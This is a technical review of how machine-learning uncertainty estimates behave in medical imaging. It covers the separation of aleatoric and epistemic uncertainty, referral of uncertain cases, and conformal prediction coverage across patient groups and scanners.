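Suppose motion has ruined a scan, and half the members of an ensemble give a haemorrhage probability of 0.37 while the rest give 0.63. Each output has an entropy of 0.95 bits, so the aleatoric estimate is 0.95 bits. Total uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit, so the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.05 bits, even if the patient belongs to a group the model has never seen. A clear scan of the same patient might produce outputs of 0.95 and 0.05, which would raise the epistemic estimate to about 0.71 bits. If the hospital called in a human reader whenever the epistemic estimate passed 0.3 bits, it would recognise this patient as unfamiliar only when the scan was clear.

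De Jong and colleagues use artificial data to demonstrate the limit, which they credit to Wimmer and colleagues. They created two categories that barely overlapped on the left of a graph and overlapped heavily on the right. A network trained on this data should have had high epistemic uncertainty beyond both ends, where it had no examples. Its epistemic estimate was high beyond the left end but not beyond the right, where its aleatoric estimate was already high.

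The low epistemic value is defensible if the scan is truly unreadable, because a better model would not help much and the correct response is a new scan. But the aleatoric estimate may be wrong, since a model that has never seen such patients may treat a scan as unreadable when a specialist could interpret it. The low epistemic value also doesn't show that the patient is familiar to the model, so the hospital should calculate both estimates again after the new scan.

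The limit rises with the number of possible answers. With K categories, the total can reach log₂ K bits, or 2 bits for four categories. A chest X-ray model that gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each disease still has a limit of 1 bit per disease.

Another approach avoids a shared limit by having each ensemble member output a variance along with its main prediction. The aleatoric estimate is the average of these variances, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the main predictions across members. De Jong and colleagues found in tests that this approach separated the two types less well than the entropy formulas did. When they added wrong labels to the training data, both estimates rose.

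### Testing whether the estimates affect each other

De Jong and colleagues set two conditions for separating the types of uncertainty. The estimates must be consistent, meaning each rises with the true uncertainty of its own type. They must also be orthogonal, meaning neither follows the true uncertainty of the other type when the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

A model's estimates can be consistent, meaning that each correlates with the true uncertainty of its own type, without separating the two types. Suppose the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties vary independently and by equal amounts, and a model reports their sum as both estimates. Each estimate then has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the true uncertainty of its own type. Both estimates are consistent, but they are always equal, so they can't be used to identify the cause of the uncertainty.

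Nobody can observe the true values directly. De Jong and colleagues therefore changed the training data in ways that should affect only one type of uncertainty, and used the resulting loss of accuracy as a measure of how much that type had changed.

- To raise epistemic uncertainty, they trained models on smaller and smaller fractions of the data, down to 1%.
- To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they randomly changed the labels of a growing share of the training images.

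They combined the results into one error score:

error = ¼ ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| )

Here u_a and u_e are the model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates, U_a and U_e are the true uncertainties, and ρ is the correlation between them. The error is 0 if each estimate correlates perfectly with its own type of uncertainty and not at all with the other. The table shows results for deep ensembles with the entropy formulas. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

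| Size of the correlation | Ideal | ImageNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric estimate with label noise | 1 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| Epistemic estimate with scarcity | 1 | 0.974 | 0.958 | 0.734 |
| Aleatoric estimate with scarcity | 0 | 0.947 | 0.902 | Above 0.9 |
| Epistemic estimate with label noise | 0 | 0.015 | 0.312 | Above 0.9 |
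| Error score | 0 | 0.248 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

On ImageNet, label noise had almost no effect on the epistemic estimate, but data scarcity strongly affected the aleatoric one. This gives some reason to trust a high epistemic estimate more than a high aleatoric one.

The correlations are reported to three decimal places, but the evidence doesn't support that much precision. Training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so each correlation comes from a single run with only four dataset sizes or four levels of label noise. The correlations also don't measure how much an estimate changed. An aleatoric estimate that rose by 1% in even steps would have the same correlation as one that doubled in even steps.

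The direction of the leakage varies as well. In the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained from scratch, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set shrank, probably because networks can memorise a small training set and then give confident but conflicting answers. The estimate rose in the pretrained ensemble, and also in a simpler test when networks had too few training steps to learn the pattern. A hospital can't correct for the leakage with a fixed adjustment, because scarce training data may make scans look either more or less ambiguous.

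#### Label noise is not an imaging artefact

De Jong and colleagues changed labels and left every image as it was, so the images looked no less familiar. Artefacts change the images themselves, so the correlation of 0.015 is not evidence that artefacts leave the epistemic estimate unchanged. De Jong and colleagues decided against using damaged images because it is unclear whether the damage makes the answer more random or only harder to learn. Scott and colleagues' results suggest that image noise raises epistemic estimates.

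In de Jong and colleagues' experiment, wrong labels raised the aleatoric estimate, but in Scott and colleagues' experiment, the mislabelled images did not have higher uncertainty than the others. These results are compatible because, when labels are wrong at random, a model can learn that labels for a whole kind of image are unreliable without learning which individual labels are wrong.

The scarcity test also differs from under-representation of a patient group, because De Jong and colleagues shrank the whole dataset by removing images evenly from every category. Finally, these experiments measured average uncertainty over a test set, whereas a hospital has to make decisions about individual scans. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the separate estimates are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box".

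### Pretrained models

The last column of the table is important because developers often fine-tune pretrained networks for medical tasks. In the pretrained ensemble, the epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate closely followed both types of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned all three members from the same pretrained network, so they probably stayed more alike than networks with different random starting weights would have.

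Toure and Stephens found a similar problem with a different method. They added wrong labels to the training data and compared the relative changes in the two estimates:

R = (relative change in epistemic estimate) / (relative change in aleatoric estimate)

An R of 0 means that label noise left the epistemic estimate unchanged. For mutual information, the size of R was at most 0.04 when every layer of a network was trained on CIFAR-10. It was between 0.74 and 1.83 when a pretrained network was kept fixed and only a new final part was trained. At 0.74, if the aleatoric estimate doubled, the epistemic estimate would change by 74%.

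Neither comparison isolates the effect of pretraining. De Jong and colleagues compared ten small networks trained from scratch with three larger pretrained ones. Toure and Stephens also used a larger network in the pretrained case, and they kept it fixed instead of fine-tuning all of it. A cleaner test would train the same network design with and without pretraining. Still, two teams using different methods found much worse separation in pretrained models, so developers have good reason to test a fine-tuned medical model instead of relying on results for models trained from scratch.

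### The dispute over correlated estimates

An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), concluded that the formulas fail because the two estimates rise and fall together. Across twelve methods on ImageNet, the rank correlation between a model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. If the two estimates nearly always rank images in the same order, they can hardly be used to tell different causes apart.

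De Jong and colleagues object that accurate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be correlated if the true uncertainties are. If a hospital's portable X-rays tended to be blurrier and to come from kinds of patient that are rare in the training data, an accurate model would give high estimates of both uncertainties for many of the same images. A model that always gave the same number for both would also have correlated estimates, so the correlation alone can't show which model is accurate.

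Mucsányi and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They expected some unavoidable correlation because ambiguous photographs are relatively scarce in ImageNet. To estimate it, they compared the models' epistemic estimates with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45, much lower than the correlations the formulas produced. But both measures are imperfect substitutes for the true uncertainties, and measurement errors usually weaken a correlation, so the unavoidable correlation may be higher than 0.45.

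De Jong and colleagues are right that a high correlation doesn't prove failure, but they overstate its value by calling it a sign of a well-calibrated model. Their own proof shows that a useless pair of identical estimates would be correlated too. The two studies' results may also differ because Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks, while de Jong and colleagues trained their ImageNet ensemble from scratch.

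Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing two separate methods instead of splitting one score. They measured aleatoric uncertainty with the output of an ordinary classifier and epistemic uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.15.

This pair would still not solve the hospital's problem. Mucsányi and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty by checking whether each score could distinguish damaged photographs from clean ones. They had tuned the Mahalanobis score on photographs with the same kinds and level of damage as the test photographs, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was more severe. A score chosen this way detects artefacts, so a high value would not show that the patient's group was under-represented.

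### Tests on medical images

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested 19 combinations of methods for estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They used three medical datasets in which four or five experts had outlined each image, so they could compare the aleatoric estimates with disagreement between experts. They also tested whether the epistemic estimates could detect out-of-distribution images.

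| Dataset | What the model outlines | Images counted as out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| LIDC-IDRI, CT | Lung nodules | Scans with added blur, noise or contrast changes |
| MMIS NPC-170, MRI | Tumours behind the nose | Scans with added ringing or noise, or brightness changes that imitate other scanners |
| Chákṣu, retinal photographs | The optic disc and cup, where the nerve leaves the eye | Photographs from two other makes of camera |

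To summarise how well the estimates matched their intended purposes, Christensen and colleagues defined a score:

Δ = s · (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

For detecting out-of-distribution images, U_c is the AUC of the epistemic estimate, which should do better in theory, and U_i is the AUC of the aleatoric estimate. The sign s is 1 when higher values are better and −1 when lower ones are. Δ would be about 0.08 if the epistemic estimate had an AUC of 0.80 and the aleatoric estimate 0.70, and 0 if both had the same AUC.

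For most combinations and tasks, the estimate that theory favours did better. Ensembles of ordinary networks performed best overall. These results are encouraging for hospitals that want to use an epistemic score to detect unusual images. But the choice of aleatoric method also affected how well the epistemic estimate detected those images, especially on CT, so the two estimates were not fully separate.

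The test also could not show whether the estimates distinguish artefacts from unfamiliar equipment, because it counted both as out-of-distribution. An epistemic estimate that rose equally for both would score very well, but the hospital would not know whether to repeat the scan or call a reader. Christensen and colleagues caution that Δ does not directly measure whether the two estimates depend on each other.

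As with the simulated brain tumours, uncertainty is highest at the edges, so larger nodules tend to have higher uncertainty scores. To avoid flagging every large nodule, Christensen and colleagues divided the total uncertainty in each image by the length of the outline. On CT, this worked better than the other methods they tried, including a simple average over the image.

### Epistemic collapse in large models

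Christensen and colleagues found that in every combination with a separate method for epistemic uncertainty, the average epistemic estimate was less than a fifth of the average aleatoric one, even on out-of-distribution images. They call this epistemic collapse, in which ensemble members or repeated runs give nearly the same answer and the epistemic estimate is close to zero.

They cite earlier work showing that the problem gets worse as networks grow. One explanation, from the machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch, is that a large network itself acts like an ensemble. If each network already averages many internal predictions, the networks will differ less from one another. For example, the average of 25 independent predictions has a fifth of the spread of a single prediction.

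This can change the estimates even when the final answer stays the same:

| Outputs of the ensemble members | Mean | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.30, half 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Half 0.46, half 0.54 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

In the bottom row, the spread is five times smaller and the epistemic estimate about 25 times smaller. The scan and the training data are the same, but almost all the uncertainty now looks aleatoric. A hospital that responded to whichever estimate was larger would nearly always repeat the scan.

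A low ratio does not prove collapse. Even the ensemble with no information, whose outputs were spread evenly from 0 to 1, had a ratio of only 0.39. The edges of tumours and nodules may also be truly ambiguous, which would lower the ratio. Christensen and colleagues used networks of similar size, so they did not test whether size caused the low ratios.

Small epistemic estimates can still be useful if they rank scans correctly. Ensembles in this study detected out-of-distribution images well despite their low ratios of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty. Developers could therefore compare a scan's epistemic estimate with those of other scans rather than with its aleatoric estimate. Multiplying every epistemic estimate by the same constant would bring the two types of estimate closer in size but would not change how the epistemic estimates rank scans. Christensen and colleagues tried this scaling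 before adding the two estimates together and found that it did not help.

### Using the physics of the scanner

In MRI reconstruction, researchers know which measurements the scanner took, which gives them information beyond the model's outputs. When a network fills in the k-space data that a shortened scan left out, the uncertainty comes partly from noise in the measurements and partly from the missing data.

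Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, use this knowledge to separate the two sources. They divide the image into a part that the measurements determine, α, and a part that they leave open, β. If y stands for the noisy measurements, the uncertainty about β is

Var(β | y) = E[Var(β | α)] + Var(E[β | α])

The averages and variances over α reflect how uncertain α remains after the noisy scan. The term E[Var(β | α)] is the uncertainty about β that would remain even if α were known exactly. The other term, Var(E[β | α]), is the uncertainty added because noise leaves α uncertain and the best guess for β depends on α.

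Suppose the best guess for β is half of α, and β varies around this guess with a variance of 1. If noise leaves α with a variance of 0.8, the total variance of β is 1 + 0.5² × 0.8 = 1.2. Averaging four repeated scans could cut the noise variance to 0.2 and the total to 1.05. But no number of identical repeats could bring the total below 1, because the scanner would leave out the same measurements each time. To reduce it further, the hospital would have to measure more of k-space.

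Guo, Deng and Grover applied the method to knee MRI with only 25% of the k-space data. As they added noise, the total uncertainty rose while the part due to missing measurements stayed about the same. This illustrates the formula more than it tests it, because they calculated that part from the noise-free α, which added noise could not affect. They knew the noise-free α because they had the complete images, whereas a hospital would have only the noisy scan.

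The method distinguishes acquisition problems that call for a repeat scan from those that call for a longer or different scan. It doesn't show whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. The network learns from its training images what the missing part usually looks like, so it may underestimate the range of possibilities for a patient with unusual anatomy.

Checking the quality of the reconstruction would not necessarily reveal such a mistake. In a separate test, Guo, Deng and Grover simulated scalp recordings of electrical activity and used two models to work out where in the brain the activity came from. The average reconstructions were almost equally accurate, with correlations of 0.698 and 0.693 with the true activity, but one model tended to make the unmeasured part too strong and the other too weak.

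The method also needs an exact description of how the scanner produced its measurements. The hospital has this when it deliberately leaves out part of k-space. When a patient moves, the measurements depend on how and when the patient moved, which the hospital usually doesn't know. For the 70-year-old's blurry scan, someone would first have to estimate the movement, and that estimate would add its own uncertainty.

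## How uncertainty scores behave across patient groups

An uncertainty score that can't be traced to a cause could still protect under-represented patients if it tends to be higher for them. The 24-year-old's clear scan would then reach a radiologist. But a shortage of training examples doesn't always raise uncertainty, because several networks can learn the same wrong rule and give matching outputs. Researchers have therefore measured the scores that different patient groups receive.

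### Breast density, race and scanner type

In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) used about 108,000 mammograms from 21,729 patients at 33 clinical sites. They trained a network to sort breast density into the four categories radiologists use, from entirely fatty to extremely dense. For each test image, they ran the network 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout, then averaged the results for each patient. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

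They measured agreement with the radiologists' ratings by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their version gives partial credit when the network predicts a neighbouring category.

Two of the uncertainty scores gave very different results. Softmax uncertainty is one minus the highest average probability. Prediction variance measures how much the probabilities vary across the 100 runs, which makes it a dropout version of ensemble disagreement.

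| Group | Share of data | Kappa | Softmax uncertainty | Prediction variance (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senograph scanner | 55.8% | 0.658 | 0.280 | 3.4 |
| Senoscan scanner | 36.4% | 0.641 | 0.304 | 3.7 |
| ADS scanner | 5.4% | 0.599 | 0.272 | 3.2 |
| Other scanners | 2.5% | 0.551 | 0.270 | 5.9 |
| White patients | 80.7% | 0.647 | 0.287 | 3.5 |
| Black patients | 13.1% | 0.641 | 0.292 | 3.9 |
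| Hispanic patients | 3.7% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 4.3 |
| Asian patients | 1.8% | 0.627 | 0.296 | 3.5 |
| Patients of other races | 0.7% | 0.625 | 0.286 | 3.7 |

The network did worst on the "other" scanners, yet its softmax uncertainty was lowest there. The difference from the ADS scanner is too small to matter, but a hospital relying on softmax uncertainty would have had no warning that the rarest scanners gave the least reliable results. Prediction variance would have clearly shown the problem.

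Softmax uncertainty and variance can disagree because softmax uncertainty depends only on the average output. An image that gets a probability of 0.72 in every run has zero variance, but its softmax uncertainty is higher than that of an image that gets 0.81 in half the runs and 0.65 in the other half, for an average of 0.73.

A group's share of the data did not determine how well the network performed, which was also true of the model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Hispanic patients had a lower kappa than Asian patients, although there were twice as many Hispanic patients. Like the rarest scanners, they had the lowest softmax uncertainty and the highest variance in their category, but the differences were small. Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between race and uncertainty, but found a moderate one between uncertainty and the number of examples from each scanner.

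Uncertainty tracked rarity more closely for the breast density categories. Softmax uncertainty was 0.301 for fatty breasts (10.8% of the data) and 0.307 for extremely dense ones (7.1%), compared with 0.279 and 0.291 for the two common categories. This may be because the network is trained on labels for density, but not for race or scanner type, so the rarity of a density category directly affects the network's probabilities.

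The low kappa for Hispanic patients may not come from scarcity. Kappa also depends on how evenly a group's patients are spread across the categories. If the network agrees with radiologists 80% of the time, kappa is 0.67 when chance agreement is 40%, but only 0.50 when most patients fall into one category and chance agreement is 60%. Lu and colleagues reported race and scanner type separately, so the low kappa could also reflect rarer scanners at the sites Hispanic patients attended. They did not measure image quality, so the high variance for rare scanners could mean that the images were unfamiliar or that they were poor.

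### Referring the least certain cases

Many proposals for using uncertainty in hospitals rely on referral, in which the model handles the cases it is most certain about and passes the rest to a human reader. Researchers also call this selective prediction. Lu and colleagues tested whether it made the network's performance more equal. At each uncertainty threshold r, they compared every pair of groups on the cases that the network kept:

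gap(r) = average over pairs (A, A′) of |κ_A(r) − κ_A′(r)|

In this formula κ_A(r) is the kappa for group A among cases with uncertainty below r. For the four scanner categories there are six pairs, and the kappas in the table above give an average gap of about 0.06. (The published formula adds up the pairs and then averages over thresholds, but the published figures match an average over pairs.)

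| Average gap in kappa | 1% referred | 10% referred | 25% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between scanners, softmax uncertainty | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Between scanners, prediction variance | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Between races, softmax uncertainty | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.059 |
| Between races, prediction variance | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.047 |

Referring a quarter of the cases to a reader widened the gap between scanners when softmax uncertainty was used to choose the cases, but narrowed it when prediction variance was used. This is probably because softmax uncertainty left the network with many cases from the rarest scanners that it got wrong, whereas prediction variance referred more of those cases to a reader.

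Lu and colleagues found similar overall performance with all four scores they tested, and overall kappa rose from 0.646 to 0.682 when 25% of cases were referred. A developer who chose a score by overall kappa could therefore have widened the scanner gap without noticing. The gap between races grew under all four scores, including variance, though chance may explain some of the change because the groups were so small.

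### Confident errors

Referring cases by uncertainty can catch only the errors that the model is uncertain about. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed that models are often confidently wrong about the groups on which they perform worst. They used five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays, each with a misleading clue that usually accompanies the correct answer. In the X-rays, the task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the clue was a support device such as a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube can miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and doctors may not yet have diagnosed or treated them.

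Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more answers, but the worst-served group did not always benefit. On photographs of celebrities, this group's accuracy fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident. On the X-rays, the group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. In a task about the logical relation between sentences, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

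Jones, Sagawa and colleagues also calculated the results if each model kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across patients or examples regardless of group. The worst group would have done better than it did under real referral. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

They explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Referral with threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. What remains is the correct answers above τ and the errors below −τ. The following example assumes that margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 1:

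| Group's average margin | Accuracy with no referral | Share of cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |

Referral raises accuracy in the group that starts at 60%, but raises it more in the group that starts at 84%, so the gap grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy falls in the group that starts at 31%, because most of the model's confident answers for that group are wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions of a certain shape, including this one, referral steadily raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below.

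Few models are wrong about more than half of all young patients or all women. A model could more plausibly miss more than half of the *diseased* patients in a group. The five networks that agreed on a wrong answer for a 24-year-old with a haemorrhage might do this. Referring uncertain cases would leave such errors in place and remove less certain answers, some of them correct.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues reduced the problem by training models with GroupDRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest training loss. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any referral, and referral then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires developers to know each training example's group, including which patients had the misleading clue.

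### Which patients lose from referral

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives a different reason why referral can be unfair. It cites several studies to support the view that predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can amplify existing disparities. The mammography results fit this pattern for prediction variance on the rarest scanners, but not for softmax uncertainty.

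Both high and low uncertainty can harm an under-represented group. If the group's scores are too low, the model keeps cases it gets wrong. If they are high, more of the group's patients go to a human reader, which is the right response to a clear but unfamiliar scan. But those patients may wait longer, and they benefit less from the model than other patients do. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) objects to confidence-based referral because it disproportionately affects small subgroups. Its alternative withholds a prediction only when the data provide enough evidence to reject both possible answers.

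*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 133 disease classifiers and traced group differences to the shared decision threshold, an issue that Bernhardt and colleagues raised in the dispute over underdiagnosis. A referral threshold is also shared, so it could have a similar effect.

The outcome of a referral depends on the clinician who reads the case. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases with several possible diagnoses, where the AI withheld some predictions. Clinicians missed more diagnoses as a result, possibly because they took a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. This happened among clinicians new to AI but not among experienced users, though some participants may not have understood what a withheld prediction meant. If a model withholds more predictions for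 one patient group, more of these missed diagnoses would occur in that group.

### When balanced training data make the scores worse

Balancing the training data is a common way to narrow a performance gap. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, asked what it does to uncertainty. They compared standard training, training on equal numbers from two groups, and GroupDRO on three tasks:

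- classifying skin lesions, with patients split at age 60
- outlining brain tumours on MRI, with patients split by the size of the tumour
- predicting scores on two Alzheimer's tests, ADAS-13 and MMSE, from brain MRI, with patients split at age 70

For each task, they trained three networks and ran each 20 times with dropout, which gave 60 outputs per image. They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and measured the gap between the groups on the remaining predictions. If the uncertainty scores work equally well for both groups, the gap should shrink and performance should not fall.

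| Gap as uncertain predictions were removed | Standard training | Balanced data | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, overall accuracy | Narrowed | Widened | Widened slightly |
| Whole brain tumour | Narrowed | Widened | Narrowed |
| Alzheimer's, MMSE score | Narrowed | Widened | Narrowed |
| Alzheimer's, ADAS-13 score | Did not narrow | Widened | Narrowed |

Balancing reduced the initial gap on skin lesions and whole tumours, and slightly on the Alzheimer's scores. But the gap grew as Mehta and colleagues removed uncertain predictions, which suggests the model was making confident errors in one group. For two smaller parts of the brain tumour, the gap did not grow, but performance fell for both groups. A hospital that checked only the gap before referral would have preferred the balanced model, even though referral would have undone some of its advantage.

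Standard training did better than Jones, Sagawa and colleagues' results would suggest. Referral narrowed the gap on three of the four measures, so the model was at least somewhat less certain about its extra errors in the worse-served group. Fewer of the errors were confident, perhaps because the groups in this study did not depend on a misleading clue.

The experiment doesn't show that balance itself damages uncertainty scores. Mehta and colleagues balanced the data by discarding examples, so the balanced models also had less to learn from:

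| Training images | Standard | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours | 168 large, 30 small | 30 large, 30 small |
| Alzheimer's scores | 163 under 70, 440 aged 70 or over | 163 in each age group |

The brain tumour model lost more than two-thirds of its training data, which could itself have made it overconfident. Collecting more images from the smaller group might avoid the problem. The tumour-size and Alzheimer's age splits were chosen for their clear performance gaps, so the gaps may be larger than a typical choice of groups would show.

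GroupDRO kept all the data and did best on the Alzheimer's scores, with lower errors and a smaller gap between groups. On skin lesions, it improved accuracy for common types but did not consistently produce fair uncertainty scores.

### Coverage guaranteed on average

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a classifier, a simple version works as follows:

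1. Developers set aside n labelled cases for calibration and give each a score of one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis.
2. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the error rate they will accept.
3. For a new patient, the answer set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, each answer set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. The coverage, which is how often the set contains the correct diagnosis, will be at least 90% if new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. Clear cases tend to produce sets with one diagnosis, and uncertain cases tend to produce larger sets.

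The guarantee applies to average coverage across all patients. If coverage is 93% for nine-tenths of patients and 63% for the rest, the average is still 90%.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, found a larger failure in photographs of mouth lesions. Only 129 of the 2,270 lesion images showed cancer. With a target of 80%, overall coverage was 84%, but coverage for cancer was 44%. After they added 750 AI-generated cancer images to the training data, coverage rose to 76% for cancer but fell from 84% to 67% for benign lesions. The size of the improvement for cancer is uncertain because the two test sets were different and contained only 34 and 84 cancers.

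Coverage in the same dataset was fairly stable across age, sex, smoking and betel-chewing groups. Coverage on skin images was somewhat lower for patients over 60. Ghosh and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for these comparisons, but their results suggest that checking coverage only by age and sex could miss the group with the worst coverage, which here was patients with cancer.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's markers from brain imaging and cognitive tests, up to four years ahead. For these forecasts, conformal prediction gives a range of values instead of a set of diagnoses. The researchers chose the highest-risk group for each of several attributes before looking at the results. Average coverage met the target, but groups with high genetic risk or severe disease fell short by 6.1 percentage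 points on average. The average shortfall for demographic groups was zero, even though coverage was about 5 points short for patients aged 80 or over and up to 9 points short for those with little education.

Their abstract reports that ranges calibrated on the whole population under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. In their detailed results, the failure rate was 44% for this method and 71% for calibrating each group separately. The 57 probably include every combination in which either method failed.

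### Calibrating each group separately

Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration cases. This usually produces larger answer sets or wider ranges for groups that the shared threshold under-covered. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) reports that, in forecasts of brain volume, separate calibration reached the target coverage by widening the ranges for these groups.

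Calibrating separately for each patient group can make coverage only slightly more equal while making the size of answer sets much less equal. In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021), the team behind the mammography study calibrated separately for each skin type, using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. With a coverage target of 90%, their measure of differences in coverage between skin types fell from 0.026 to 0.024, while the matching measure for set size rose from 3.5 to 9.7. A patient whose set contains many more possible diagnoses gets a less useful answer, even if it is as likely to include the right one.

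Separate calibration is also unstable in small groups. Suppose developers want 95% coverage. With n calibration patients from a group, a new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is no higher than the largest calibration score is n / (n + 1). That is 80% for four patients and 90% for nine, and it reaches 95% only with 19. With fewer than 19, the standard rule gives an unlimited range or a set containing every diagnosis, which meets the coverage guarantee but is useless to a clinician. Zhong, Wang and colleagues used the largest available score instead, which keeps the range finite but loses the guarantee.

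The coverage guarantee holds even with 19 calibration patients, but only as an average over many possible calibration samples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that with few calibration cases, the coverage a hospital actually gets can often be far below the target. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration samples is about 6.6 percentage points with 19 patients and 0.9 with 999.

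Zhong, Wang and colleagues distinguish this shortage of calibration patients from a different problem, in which a group's forecasts have more large errors than other patients' do. A threshold based on everyone is then too low for that group, no matter how many calibration patients there are. They gave each group its own threshold but never let it fall below the one for the whole population. They also pooled calibration scores from several rounds of training, which raised the typical number of scores per group and forecast date from about 17 to 78.

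| High-risk group in ADNI, target 90% | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds | Separate thresholds with both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Non-White patients | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Severe disease (CDR-SB score above 4) | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

For non-White patients, a shared threshold already exceeded the target, and separate calibration created a shortfall. The repaired range for severe disease was about twice as wide as the population's. These percentages come from only 40 to 81 follow-up visits per group. Even after the repairs, results could still fall short of the target for patients who were both rare and hard to predict.

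Zhong, Wang and colleagues conclude that more data cannot fix the shortfall caused by large errors. This conclusion applies to calibration data, since they left the forecasting model unchanged. If the errors were large because the model had trained on few such patients, more training data might reduce them.

It may be possible to improve coverage without much larger answer sets. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns which patients have similar patterns of error, without using race or sex. They tested it on breast tissue images with four possible diagnoses, using the diagnoses as groups and a coverage target of 90%.

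| Method | Overall coverage | Average set size | Average distance of groups from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 89.2% | 2.9 | 15.7 points |
| Separate calibration for every group | 97.4% | 3.9 | 11.6 points |
| Learned similarity | 91.9% | 2.2 | 6.2 points |

With separate calibration, the average set contained nearly all four diagnoses, so it ruled out almost nothing. Separate calibration missed the target partly because it covered some groups too often. On hospital records grouped by race, sex and insurance, the learned method reduced the average distance from 27.1 to 0.8 points, although results with a single threshold varied greatly between runs.

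### Set size as a measure of fairness

Some researchers use the size of answer sets to check whether a model is less certain about one group. Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, applied conformal uncertainty to skin lesions across sex, age and ethnic groups. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* compared set sizes on microscope slides of lung cancer between race and sex groups.

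The patient group with higher uncertainty can change from one task to another. *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025) measured uncertainty by set size in brain and kidney cancer. When the model graded tumours, uncertainty was higher for men with either cancer. When it predicted survival, uncertainty was higher for women with brain cancer and for men with kidney cancer.

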